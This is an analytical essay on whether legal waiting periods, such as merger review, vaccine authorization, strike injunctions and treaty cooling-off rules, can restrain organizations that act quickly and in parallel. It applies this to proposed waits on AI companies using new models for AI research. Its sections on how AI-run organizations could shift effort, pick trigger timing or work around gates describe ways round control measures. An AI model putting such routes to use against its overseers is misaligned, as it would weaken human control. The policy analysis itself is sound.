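# Do Fixed Waiting Periods Constrain Organizations That Act Continuously and in Parallel?

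## What does a waiting period hold back, and what does it leave free?

A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass between giving notice of an act and carrying it out. In the United States, for example, two firms that agree on a large enough merger must notify the government and then wait 30 days before closing the deal. The rule delays the merger but leaves each firm free to do nearly everything else during those 30 days, including hiring, investing, signing up customers and setting its own strategy.

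It is less clear whether a rule like that could restrain an organization that acts continuously and does many things at once, and the question is now a practical one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible US legislation that includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new AI model to help build the next one.

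### The parts of a gate

A gate is a rule that forbids an act until a wait has ended or someone has given permission. The merger gate, which Congress created in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, consists of a trigger, a notice, a waiting period, a ban and an expiry.

A waiting period's trigger defines which acts the rule covers. For mergers, the trigger is mostly financial. Under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), firms must give notice of a deal worth more than $133.9 million if they are big enough (roughly, one with $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other with $26.8 million). Above $535.5 million, they must give notice regardless of their size. Some kinds of purchase are exempt.

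The buyer and seller then each notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, the two agencies that enforce American competition law, by filing forms about their business and industry. The filing fee in 2026 ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the size of the deal.

Under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 18a*, the waiting period starts on the day the agencies receive the filing and ends on the thirtieth day after, or the fifteenth for a cash tender offer, which is an open bid to shareholders for their shares. The agencies can end the wait early or extend it. According to the FTC, an agency that wants to know more sends both firms a "second request" for documents and data, and the firms may not close until they have substantially complied and then waited again, typically for another 30 days. So the period is fixed only for firms whose deal raises no questions,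 which is most of them. The FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported deals and 41 second requests, or 2.1% of the deals in which the agencies could have made one. Lantheus and Curium, which had hoped to close their deal in the first half of 2027, received second requests on October 21, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FTC Extends Antitrust Review of Planned Lantheus-Curium Merger* (2026), they now face a longer review before they can close.

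The ban on acting during the waiting period takes the most policing, because two firms can merge in practice without signing the closing papers. According to the US government's contribution to the OECD's *Suspensory Effects of Merger Notifications and Gun Jumping* (2018), the buyer may not take "beneficial ownership" early, and the agencies judge ownership by who bears the risk of loss, who stands to gain and who makes the normal business decisions. Lawyers call a breach gun-jumping. When Smithfield Foods was buying Premium Standard Farms, Premium Standard sent Smithfield three routine purchase contracts for approval, and the case ended in a $900,000 penalty. Titan Wheel paid a $130,000 penalty for running a tire plant for thirteen days before it was allowed to own it.

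The record penalty for this kind of early coordination is larger, but still small relative to the deal. According to the Justice Department's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*, the oil producer EP Energy agreed in July 2021 to sell itself for $1.4 billion, then let the buyer and a sister company take over much of its daily business and stopped drilling wells it had planned. The three companies agreed in January 2025 to pay $5.6 million, about 0.4% of the sale price. The maximum fine was $53,088 per day at the start of 2026, according to JD Supra's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

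Then the clock runs out. In the merger gate, silence means yes: unless an agency has won a court order, the firms may close.

### Delay, objection and permission

Gates that look alike from the outside can differ a great deal in what happens at expiry.

A pure delay requires only that time pass. Anthropic adopted one in late 2026. The company says that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and considers it far too short to matter. The value of a pure delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up, which assumes that the work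 gets done and that someone acts on its findings.

The merger rule delays a deal to give an agency time to object. The agency has lawyers and the power to demand documents, so it can use the wait to review the file and go to court before the deal closes. This makes the rule a stronger constraint than a 30-day delay alone. In fiscal 2025 the two agencies took action against 18 deals, and in four of those cases the firms abandoned the deal before either agency had filed suit.

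A permission requirement is stricter than a waiting period because the act stays forbidden until an official approves it, no matter how much time passes. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

If the official is slow, understaffed or baffled, a delay with a right to object still lets the act go ahead when the period ends, and the public bears the risk of whatever the official missed, whereas a permission rule makes the applicant wait longer. For an organization that moves much faster than its regulator, the choice between these rules may well matter more than the length of the waiting period, since doubling a 30-day wait does little good if the official would need a year to understand the filing.

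### Two claims against waiting

Congress had a narrow purpose in 1976, which was to keep merging firms separate while the government found out whether they should stay separate. Before the Act, the FTC and Justice Department recall, firms could and often did complete doubtful mergers before the government had properly reviewed them. The agencies then had to sue afterwards, and even when they proved a merger unlawful, courts often would not undo it. By then the two firms had combined their plants, staff and technology.

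The freedom the firms keep does not undermine that purpose. The law against gun-jumping requires them to use it, because each must go on competing as if the deal might fail. The waiting period works because the danger lies in one act. The objection to waiting periods concerns organizations whose danger lies in the sum of what they do every day. It contains two claims, and either can be true without the other.

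One claim is that a wait binds only acts that someone can name in advance, see and date. The closing of a merger easily meets this test because it has a contract, a price and a day. But in gun-jumping, control of a company can pass during the wait through small steps, such as contracts and business cards, none of which is itself "the merger". The buyer of a firm called DigiCourse, for example, gave its own business cards to DigiCourse's executives during the wait. The agencies have coped tolerably well by looking at substance, helped by the fact that the firms have already filed. According to the US note to the OECD, evidence of gun-jumping usually comes to light while the agencies are investigating the deal itself, often in the firms' own documents. A large, visible act such as a merger gives officials a reason to look for small ones that they would otherwise not investigate.

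The other claim is that an organization can do so much else during the wait that delaying one act hardly slows it. Merging companies can clearly do a lot of other work while they wait, but how much the delay slows them depends on how well that work can substitute for the merger. A manufacturer waiting to buy a rival's factory can start building its own, while a company whose only plan was to be bought has no such alternative.

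Merger practice also offers some evidence against this claim. Sellers commonly sign contracts that require the buyer's consent for large capital projects, major asset sales or heavy borrowing until the deal closes. The agencies usually accept such clauses as long as they don't interfere with ordinary business. A waiting period may therefore stall some of these projects while the deal is pending, even though the law does not bar them.

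The claims call for different remedies. If officials cannot see or date an act, better definitions, record-keeping and inspection might fix the problem. Those measures would not help if the act is visible but the organization has plenty of other useful things to do. A government would then have to hold back more acts, or limit something that all the acts depend on.

### Why AI might sharpen both claims

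An AI-run organization is a firm, public agency or armed force in which AI systems make most of the decisions and carry them out. The objection does not depend on AI, because human firms also do many things at once, but AI could make it considerably stronger.

Suppose an AI-run firm does ten days of ordinary business in one. During a 30-day wait, it can do as much other work as an ordinary firm does in 300 days. But it also goes without 300 days' worth of whatever only the delayed act could bring, a loss that people who think waits are useless tend to overlook. Speed increases both amounts, so the net effect depends on what the firm can substitute for the delayed act.

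A waiting period constrains an organization less when AI models do its work, because they can be copied. A trained model is a large computer file, and a company can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. A human team held up by a waiting period needs time to learn another job, but copies of a model can switch to other projects at once, and the company can put more of them on whatever is still allowed.

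Parallel work by many copies also makes it harder to identify an act and say when it happened. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe AI systems inside companies that call on other AI systems, modify the code those systems rely on and launch training runs that change how later systems behave. They argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. Software can log every step a copy takes, whereas nobody logs every conversation between two merging firms. But an inspector with a log of a million small steps would still have to work out which of them counted as the act.

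### The closest existing case

The nearest thing to an AI-run organization today is a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable AI models of its time. People still choose these companies' goals, raise and spend the money, and decide what to release. Anthropic's management, for example, decided on the 14-day wait. AI does a large and growing share of the work under them. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has set his company the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Evidence from these companies therefore has some bearing on AI-run organizations, but when a rule works on these companies, it is partly because they have executives who can be sued, fined or persuaded.

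Four things such a company does with a model are easy to run together, and a gate could attach to any of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training, the process that produces a model, as a series of stages. Workers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from these examples, which takes large amounts of compute. Developers then fine-tune the model towards the behavior they want, which at present takes a good deal of human labor. In practice the stages overlap and repeat. If a waiting period starts at the end of training, a company that keeps adjusting its model therefore has some choice about when to call it finished and start the wait.

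Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The model often runs with fewer safeguards than customers would encounter and with access to the company's own code and computers. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems lack the fixed versions and launch dates that customers demand, so they can change more or less continuously.

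Release makes the model available to customers or the public. It is the easiest of the four for an outsider to see and date. The word "deploy" is ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most of the cases it examined, the term could cover more than a public or commercial release.

One internal use of a model is AI research, in which it designs experiments, analyzes the results and writes code to produce a better model. A waiting period can hold back this use of a new model while older models continue the same research, as Gould and Bostock (2026) expect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability). Anthropic's promise covers only this use. As worded, it would let the company sell a new model to the public or use it to rewrite payroll software on the day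 training ends, but the company would have to wait two weeks before using the model for research on its successors.

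## When does delaying one act delay the whole organization?

A 60-day wait may delay an organization by 60 days, by less, or not at all. It may also slow the organization for as long as the rule lasts. The effect depends on how the delayed act connects to the organization's other work, and much of it can be calculated.

### One act in a project

In the late 1950s, Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand worked out the standard way to plan a large project. A planner lists the tasks, notes which ones must finish before others can start, and looks for the longest chain, called the critical path. The critical path sets the earliest date the project can finish, according to *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Tasks off the critical path usually have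 some slack, which is the time a task can slip before it delays the whole project.

A waiting period of D days therefore delays a project by D minus the slack, or by nothing if the slack is larger:

delay = max(0, D − slack)

Suppose a company will have a product ready on day 60, the earliest it can give notice, and a distribution network ready on day 90. Without a waiting period, it launches on day 90. The product would sit in a warehouse for 30 days anyway, so it has 30 days of slack. With a 60-day wait, the company can't launch until day 120, a delay of 30 days. If the distribution network isn't ready until day 130, the product has 70 days of slack and the wait doesn't delay the launch.

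A wait shorter than the slack has no effect on the launch date, but each day beyond that delays the launch by a day. It is hard for a government to choose a length because slack differs from one company to the next, and outsiders rarely know how much there is. The same 60-day wait could delay one company's launch by a month and have no effect on its competitor's.

Companies can also create slack. GAO's *Best Practice 7* explains that a task with no slack delays the project by as long as it slips, unless later tasks on the critical path take less time than planned. Managers can make up the time by moving staff or reordering the work. In the example, the company could avoid the delay by giving notice on day 30, if the rule accepted notice of an unfinished product. The event that starts the waiting period may therefore matter as much as the period's length.

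Even a wait that fits within the slack leaves less room for other delays. Suppose the company whose distribution network is ready on day 130 finishes its product 20 days late, on day 80. With a 60-day wait, it launches on day 140 instead of day 130.

Some projects contain several gated acts. If a project has five and the company can't give notice of each until the previous one has cleared, the waits add up to 300 days. If it can give notice of all five on the same day, all the waits end after 60 days.

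### Many acts at once

Suppose an organization gives notice of one act every day, and each act must wait 60 days. Nothing clears for the first 60 days. From day 61 onwards, one act clears every day, so each act happens 60 days later than it would have without the rule, but the daily rate is the same. The organization carries out 305 acts in the first year instead of 365, and 365 in every year after that.

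The number of acts waiting at any time follows from Little's law, which John Little, an operations researcher, proved in 1961:

number waiting = rate of arrival × average wait

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a simple reason why the law holds. While a person stands in line, they add one to its length and minutes to their own wait. The total time that everyone spends in line over a day, divided by the length of the day, is the average number of people in line. The same total divided by the number of people is the average wait. The law follows from these two divisions.

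Little's law applies even when no one is serving the people in line. Little applies it to a wine cellar, where bottles just sit and age, so it also fits a legal waiting period. An organization that gives one notice a day and must wait 60 days after each has 60 acts pending. If each of the 2,006 merger deals that American firms reported in fiscal 2025 had waited exactly 30 days, about 165 would have been waiting at any moment.

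A longer waiting period increases the number of pending acts but doesn't reduce the rate at which an organization can carry them out. An organization that gives notice of ten acts a day has 600 pending under a 60-day rule and 1,200 under a 120-day rule. After the initial wait, it carries out ten acts a day under either rule.

A limit on the number of pending acts would change this. If an organization may have only K acts waiting at once, and each must wait D days, it can carry out at most K/D acts a day. With a limit of 10 and a wait of 60 days, that is one act every six days, or about 61 a year, however quickly the organization can prepare them. With a limit of one, it is about six a year. Little points out that factory managers use the same relation. A factory can raise its output only by having more work in process or by finishing each item sooner. The length of the wait matters again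 under a limit, since doubling the wait halves the rate. The obvious weakness is that the limit applies to the number of notices, which gives the organization a reason to pack more into each one.

The officials who read the notices also have limited capacity. Little describes how Mark Harris, a physician, plans staffing for hospital emergency departments. If ten patients arrive each hour and a doctor can treat 2.5 of them, the department needs at least four doctors, and Harris suggests adding 10% to 20% because patients don't arrive evenly. By the same reasoning, if one notice arrives each working day and an official needs 20 working days to study it, the agency needs at least 20 officials. If an organization files ten a day, the agency needs at least 200. A longer waiting period does not reduce these numbers, because it gives notices more time in the queue but adds no one to read them.

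A large backlog can also slow the people or machines working through it. In a load test that Little reports, a server handled up to about 18 requests a second but began to fail above that rate. According to Little, keeping track of the waiting requests used up capacity the server needed to answer them.

If an organization needs an agency's permission to act and the agency has too few officials to keep up, the backlog of requests keeps growing, and the organization can act only as fast as the officials approve them. A permission rule can therefore limit how fast an organization acts even if the rule sets no explicit limit.

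All of this assumes the acts are independent. When each act builds on the result of the previous one, the organization can't prepare the next until the last has cleared, so a waiting period alone slows it as much as a limit of one pending act would.

### A gated act inside a feedback loop

AI research may depend on its own results in this way, because a company can use each new model to help build the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how building a frontier model takes both engineering and research. The better a model is at this work, the sooner the company finishes the next one.

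A simple calculation illustrates what a wait does to such a loop. Let C stand for the capability of the company's newest model, on a scale where research goes twice as fast when C is twice as high. Without a wait, C grows at a steady rate r. Now suppose that the company may use a model for research only once it is D days old. Research today then depends on what C was D days ago:

rate of change of C at time t = r × C(t − D)

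If C grows steadily at some rate g, the newest model is exp(gD) times as capable as the one the company may use. Research is slower by that factor, so g = r / exp(gD), or:

g × exp(gD) = r

Economists know this equation from studying factories and machines, which take time to build. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) traces the basic model to Michał Kalecki in 1935. It derives the same equation for an economy where new capital becomes productive only after a fixed delay, and interprets the solution as the fastest growth the economy can reach. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) proved that such an economy has exactly one path of steady growth and oscillates as it approaches that path.

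*Transient Reviving Dynamics with an Exact Solution for Delay Differential Equations* (2023) sets out the equation's exact solution, g = W(rD)/D, where W is the Lambert W function, which undoes multiplying a number by its own exponential. For a 60-day wait, the solution gives the following figures.

| Growth rate without the wait (r, per year) | Growth rate with the wait (g, per year) | Share of the growth rate left | Doubling time without the wait | Doubling time with the wait |
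|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 87% | 253 days | 292 days |
| 2 | 1.55 | 78% | 126 days | 163 days |
| 10 | 4.65 | 47% | 25 days | 54 days |
| 50 | 9.87 | 20% | 5 days | 26 days |

The wait reduces the growth rate by a larger proportion when the loop runs faster. At r = 2, capability would rise about 7.4-fold in a year without the wait and 4.7-fold with it. At r = 10, it would rise about 22,000-fold without the wait and 105-fold with it. The effect is larger at r = 10 because the newest model improves more over the permitted one in 60 days, by a factor of 2.15 compared with 1.29 at r = 2.

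As a rule of thumb, a wait starts to slow growth substantially when it is about as long as 1/r, the loop's time scale. The growth rate then falls to 57% of what it would have been. A 60-day wait reaches this point when capability would otherwise double about every six weeks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds a similar effect in a model where investment adjusts gradually instead of after a fixed delay. With that paper's numbers, the loop's time scale is 18 months. A delay about that long cuts growth to roughly 60% of what it would have been, while much shorter delays have little effect.

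These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast of AI research, which researchers have estimated separately. The calculation assumes that a company can do research only as well as its 60-day-old model allows, which is probably its most important assumption. If the older model does the same research at 95% of the newest one's speed, the wait slows the company's research by only 5%. The gap may also differ by task. For example, an older model might write code nearly as well as its successor but be noticeably worse at choosing experiments.

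A company can also improve the models it is still allowed to use. Suppose it can pass on four-fifths of each gain to its older models immediately, by giving them better tools or running them more cheaply, and only the last fifth has to wait 60 days. Then a growth rate of r = 2 falls to about 1.89 instead of 1.55, and r = 10 falls to about 8.5 instead of 4.65. The fast loop (r = 10) therefore loses about 15% of its growth rate instead of more than half.

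AI companies already face a natural delay of this kind, because training a new model takes months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, estimates how much training time would slow AI systems that had taken over AI research and were improving their own software. In its central case, if training took no time, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With training time, it would have to double about six times, because the company would use one doubling to make its training runs twice as fast. Progress would then take only about 20% longer to speed up.

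That mild result depends on the company shortening its training runs in advance. Forethought also modeled a company whose training runs still take 100 days when AI takes over the research, and found that the acceleration takes about 16 months instead of five. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long as it would without retraining. A company can shorten its training runs but not a legal waiting period, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a fixed 60-day rule. Forethought adds that improvements made after training, or in how efficiently a model runs, could let progress continue without a new training run. A wait that applied only to new models would not delay these improvements.

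### Moving effort to other work

The organization may put its effort into something else instead of continuing to attempt the delayed act. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of shift in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure some better than others.

The worker has limited attention, so putting more effort into one task makes effort on the others harder. They keep adding effort to each task until the extra pay no longer justifies the extra effort. If the employer pays more for the measured task, the worker moves effort towards it and away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for pupils' test scores, for example, may get higher scores but less of the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't measure. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer is better off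 paying a flat salary.

A waiting period pushes effort from the gated act toward ungated ones, because delaying the gated act's reward makes every ungated act relatively more attractive. How much effort moves depends on how strongly the two kinds of work compete for the same capacity.

In a simple version of the model, an organization puts effort a into a gated task and b into an ungated one, and each unit of effort earns 1. The cost of the effort is (a² + b²)/2 + c × a × b, where c measures how strongly the tasks compete. Suppose a wait cuts the reward for the gated task to 0.8 per unit.

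- If c is 0, the tasks don't compete. Gated effort falls from 1 to 0.8 and ungated effort stays at 1.
- If c is 0.5, gated effort falls from 0.67 to 0.40, ungated effort rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and total effort falls by 10%.
- If c is 0.9, the organization drops the gated task altogether. Ungated effort rises from 0.53 to 1, and total effort falls by only 5%.

When the tasks compete strongly, the wait almost stops the gated act but hardly slows the organization, which shifts its effort elsewhere. The public gains if the company spends the time testing its product for safety, but the rule may make things worse if the company moves into work that is just as dangerous and harder to see.

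An organization that relies on AI is probably towards the strongly competing end whenever its chips are fully in use, because compute used for one task is unavailable to others. If some of its chips are idle, the wait doesn't free up anything the organization was short of, so there is less reason to expect a shift.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered an employer who can't measure a worker's main job well. Paying more for results doesn't work then, and the employer may do better to restrict the worker's other activities, for example by banning private business during working hours. A government worried about substitution could similarly delay the most likely substitutes along with the original act.

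### Calendar time and working time

Legal waiting periods run in calendar days, however fast the organization works. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a forecast from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* of AI that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world may limit it. At 100 times human speed, an organization would do as much work during a 60-day wait as a human organization does in more than 16 years.

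The company in the earlier example had its product ready on day 60 and its distribution network on day 90. The 60-day wait after the product was ready moved the launch from day 90 to day 120, making the project a third longer. If the company did everything ten times faster, it would have the product on day 6 and the network on day 9. Finishing the network would then take up only three days of the wait instead of 30, and the launch would move from day 9 to day 66, making the project more than seven times as long.

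The result is different if only some of the work speeds up. Suppose AI designs the product in six days, but the distribution network still takes 90 because people have to rent warehouses and hire drivers. The wait then ends on day 66, and the company launches on day 90, as it would have without the wait, so the faster design has removed the delay. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. A fixed wait can be treated as another bottleneck, one that AI cannot shorten. It delays a project only if nothing else holds the project up for longer.

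An organization can make up for part of the loss by doing work that doesn't have to wait. Suppose a day's work at ordinary speed is worth 10 on the delayed act and 8 on the best alternative. Over a 60-day wait, an organization at that speed loses 120 by switching to the alternative. One that works ten times faster loses 1,200, but it also produces ten times as much, so both still produce 80% of what they would have without the wait.

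However, the fast organization may not find enough good alternatives. Suppose both organizations have a backlog of useful ungated work that would take 200 days at ordinary speed. The slower one can stay busy for the whole wait and still have plenty left. The faster one finishes the backlog in 20 days, and for the other 40 it has to find new work or do something less valuable.

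## What have organizations done while a gated act had to wait?

An organization that has to wait before one act can prepare by doing everything else, so that the gated act can follow as soon as the wait ends. For example, a drug company might fill warehouses with a vaccine it is not yet allowed to sell. An organization can also substitute another act that reaches the same end, as when a company hires a startup's staff because buying the startup would mean a merger review.

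Preparing during the wait does not let an organization carry out the gated act any earlier than the rule allows, but it leaves less work to do afterwards. If a substitute works well enough, the organization may never carry out the gated act, in which case a longer wait would make no difference.

The cases below include both, along with some organizations that broke the rule or denied that it applied. Two of the gates, for vaccines and gas turbines, are permission requirements rather than pure waiting periods.

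| Case | Gated act | What stayed free | What the organization did | Did the gated act come later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | Offering a vaccine to the public | Trials and manufacturing | Made doses in advance | Yes, probably by one to three weeks |
| West Coast ports, 2002 | Strikes, lockouts and slowdowns | Shipping and bargaining | Moved cargo; employers alleged a slowdown | It never resumed, because the two sides settled |
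| US railroads, 2020–22 | Strikes, lockouts and changes to disputed working conditions | Ordinary operations and bargaining | Bargained for almost three years | It never came, because Congress imposed a contract |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935 | Going to war | Moving troops and supplies | Built up an army, then attacked early | Probably not |
| License-and-hire deals, 2024–25 | Buying a company | Hiring and most licensing | Hired the staff and licensed the technology | The purchase never came, and the buyer didn't need it |
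| xAI's gas turbines, 2024–26 | Installing turbines that need an air permit | Much of the data center | Installed the turbines anyway | Apparently not |

### Vaccines made before anyone could use them

In 2020, a company could not offer a Covid vaccine to the American public until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted an emergency use authorization, a temporary permission for unapproved products. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants in the main trial to be at least two months past their final dose.

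Two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explain the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They write that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to observe and evaluate them. It might also reveal whether early protection was starting to fade. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full license. The two months produced the evidence the FDA needed, and a company could not get it sooner by hiring more people.

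Manufacturing had no such gate, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies started large-scale production while their trials were still running. The doses would be worthless if the vaccine failed, and in some cases the government took on that financial risk. Pfizer funded its own production, and the government promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

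By mid-October 2020, Pfizer expected the two-month safety follow-up to be the last requirement it met before seeking review of its COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had originally talked of seeking review "as early as October 2020", according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Pfizer to apply for COVID-19 vaccine EUA after mid-November safety data milestone* (2020). On October 16, *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* gave a new timetable. Pfizer expected to know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, and to reach the safety milestone in the third week of November. It expected the manufacturing data to be ready before that milestone.

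Pfizer announced on November 9 that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, and it filed on November 20. The rule therefore delayed the filing by at most 11 days after that announcement, and by less if Pfizer needed some of that time to prepare the application. The trial's final efficacy result came on November 18, so if a company preferred to file with the full result, the rule would have delayed it by at most two days.

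The delay could have been longer if Pfizer had been able to get its first result sooner. Pfizer originally planned to look at the data after 32 participants had caught Covid. According to the journal Science, the FDA strongly recommended waiting for more cases, and the companies agreed to begin at 62 because infections were rising so fast that the extra cases would come quickly. While they waited for approval of the change, they stored swabs from participants without testing them, so they may have passed 32 cases without knowing it. But Bourla said on October 27 that they had not yet reached 32 confirmed cases. Even without the two-month rule, Pfizer seems unlikely to have filed much before the end of October, so the longest plausible delay is around three weeks.

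Moderna had said it could file no earlier than November 25 (Medical Xpress, 2020). It announced its first efficacy result on November 16 and filed on November 30. According to the FDA (2020), the application rested on a median of seven weeks' follow-up, slightly short of the two-month target. Moderna sent data with a nine-week median on December 7, and the FDA authorized the vaccine later that month. The agency seems to have treated two months more as a standard for its decision than as a strict requirement for filing.

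The rule also influenced the companies before it was public. The House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the FDA had informally told manufacturers about the follow-up period in the summer, while they were designing their trials. White House officials then held up the formal guidance for weeks, partly because it would push authorization past the November election. The FDA published it on October 6. Since the companies already knew what the FDA wanted, the fight over publication probably affected their filing dates less than the requirement itself did.

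The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, and the first Americans outside the trials received it three days later. This was possible only because production had started before authorization. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. Because supply was still limited and doses made during the wait remained usable afterwards, the wait probably reduced vaccinations by less than its length suggests. It still left people unprotected for longer while the epidemic grew.

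### Strikes under two different laws

A vaccine maker and the FDA both wanted a working vaccine, but in a labor dispute each side may use the wait to weaken the other.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allows the president to seek a pause in a strike or lockout that endangers the nation's health or safety. As Fortune (2024) explains, the president appoints a board to report on the dispute and can then have the attorney general ask a federal court for an injunction. If the court agrees, work resumes for 80 days. Both sides must make every effort to settle during that time, but union members don't have to accept an offer.

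President George W. Bush obtained an injunction in October 2002, after employers closed 29 ports on the West Coast. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, accused the dockworkers' union of deliberately working slowly. According to the Board of Inquiry that Bush appointed, the association said productivity had fallen by 60% and responded with a lockout on September 27. The injunction reopened the ports but did not settle the underlying dispute.

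The 80-day wait forbade both strikes and lockouts, but its timing favored employers. According to a union account on the website of the rail union BLET, it carried them through the peak shipping season and into the slowest part of the year, when they had little urgency to bargain. Importers could bring in their holiday goods and build up stocks before another stoppage became legal, so a strike in late December would have hurt them far less than one in October.

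The dockworkers could in principle put pressure on employers by working slowly instead of striking, so the injunction banned slowdowns too. On October 23, however, the association complained to the Justice Department of a "concerted, systematic slowdown" at the ports, according to Azul (2002), in *US: West Coast shippers call for government sanctions against dockworkers*.

It is hard to know whether the complaint was right, because a port slowed by piled-up containers looks much like one where the workers are holding back. Weeks earlier, employers had made the same accusation just after a 36-hour lockout. Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Enforced 'No Work' Policy on the Docks-During Lockout*, written from the union's side, blames the slow pace then on the backlog that the lockout had created. According to a guest on PBS, employers had wanted an injunction partly because they expected to control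 slowdowns better with a federal judge supervising the docks.

The two sides reached an agreement about two months after the injunction. Business Insider reports that the union accepted new cargo-tracking technology in return for higher pay and pensions. The 80 days may have helped, but a settlement might have come anyway. After a 1971 injunction in the same industry, the dockworkers went back on strike in January 1972, a few weeks after it expired. Harley Shaiken, a labor scholar, told PBS that a cooling-off period can instead be 80 days in which "both parties steam".

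The record across all disputes is mixed. Fortune cites a Congressional Research Service count of 37 uses of the law. The parties resolved their differences about half the time, and workers went ahead with a strike nine times.

A different law, the Railway Labor Act of 1926, governs American railroads and airlines. It delays strikes and lockouts for longer and also freezes the disputed working conditions. If a railroad wants to change pay or work rules, it must give notice and negotiate. A federal board then mediates for as long as it thinks useful. When the board gives up, both sides must wait another 30 days. If the president appoints an emergency board, they must wait while it investigates and for 30 days after it reports. Until the process ends, the union may not strike over the dispute and the railroad may not impose the change.

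In 1969 the Supreme Court held that this freeze covers actual working conditions, whether or not the union's contract mentions them. The Detroit and Toledo Shore Line Railroad wanted to make some crews start work at a new location, miles from their usual yard. The company argued that it could do this during the dispute because its contract with the union didn't forbid it. The Court rejected that argument, reasoning that a union could hardly be expected to put off its strike while the employer went ahead with the change they were arguing about.

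Under this law, a railroad can't make the disputed change gradually during the wait. A freeze counters substitution directly by holding back the other acts that would give one side what it wants.

The national rail dispute of 2020–22 shows how strongly the law can bind. Bargaining began in early 2020, and mediation ended only in June 2022. An emergency board reported that August, and the two sides reached tentative agreements in September, but members of several unions voted theirs down. In December, before anyone had gone on strike, Congress imposed a contract with raises of 24% over five years. Freezing conditions during a dispute favors the side that is better off under the old ones. In this case, workers waited almost three years for a new contract, during high inflation, and received back pay only at the end.

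The freeze also has gaps. In early 2022, the railroad BNSF introduced a stricter attendance policy during national bargaining. A federal judge blocked the unions from striking over it because he found that the dispute was probably "minor", meaning that it concerned how to read the existing contract and had to go to arbitration. BNSF could apply the policy in the meantime. A freeze has to define which conduct counts as part of the dispute, and an employer has an incentive to argue for a narrow definition.

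### An army built during the talks

Diplomats applied a similar idea to war. In 1913 and 1914, the US Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, signed about 30 treaties with other countries. Each side promised that if diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, it would submit the dispute to an international commission and not go to war until the commission had reported, normally within a year. Bryan hoped tempers would cool in the meantime.

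He also saw that countries could use the wait to prepare for war. Several of the treaties with Central American states included a promise not to expand military programs during the investigation, unless a third country posed a threat. The treaties with the major powers left this out. None of the treaties was ever really tested, because no two countries that had signed one came close enough to war to need its commission. The treaties were used only once, around 1990, when the United States and Chile settled the compensation for a political murder in Washington.

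The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, adopted the same principle. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, members had to submit any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council. They promised not to go to war until three months after the decision or report. The article had no rule about moving troops.

Italy and Ethiopia were both members of the League of Nations when their soldiers clashed at the oasis of Walwal in December 1934. Ethiopia appealed to the League, and the two countries eventually agreed to arbitration. Throughout 1935, while the talks continued, Italy shipped soldiers, trucks and ammunition through the Suez Canal to its colonies on Ethiopia's borders. On September 3 the arbitrators decided that neither government was to blame for the clash. Article 12 of the League's Covenant barred war for three months after the decision, until at least December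 3. Italy invaded on October 3, with more than 100,000 soldiers.

There is good evidence that waiting for the arbitration hardly delayed the invasion. At the end of December 1934, Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, had secretly ordered preparations for the conquest of Ethiopia and aimed to have the army ready by October 1935. Ethiopia's main rainy season lasts until about September, so an earlier attack would have been difficult.

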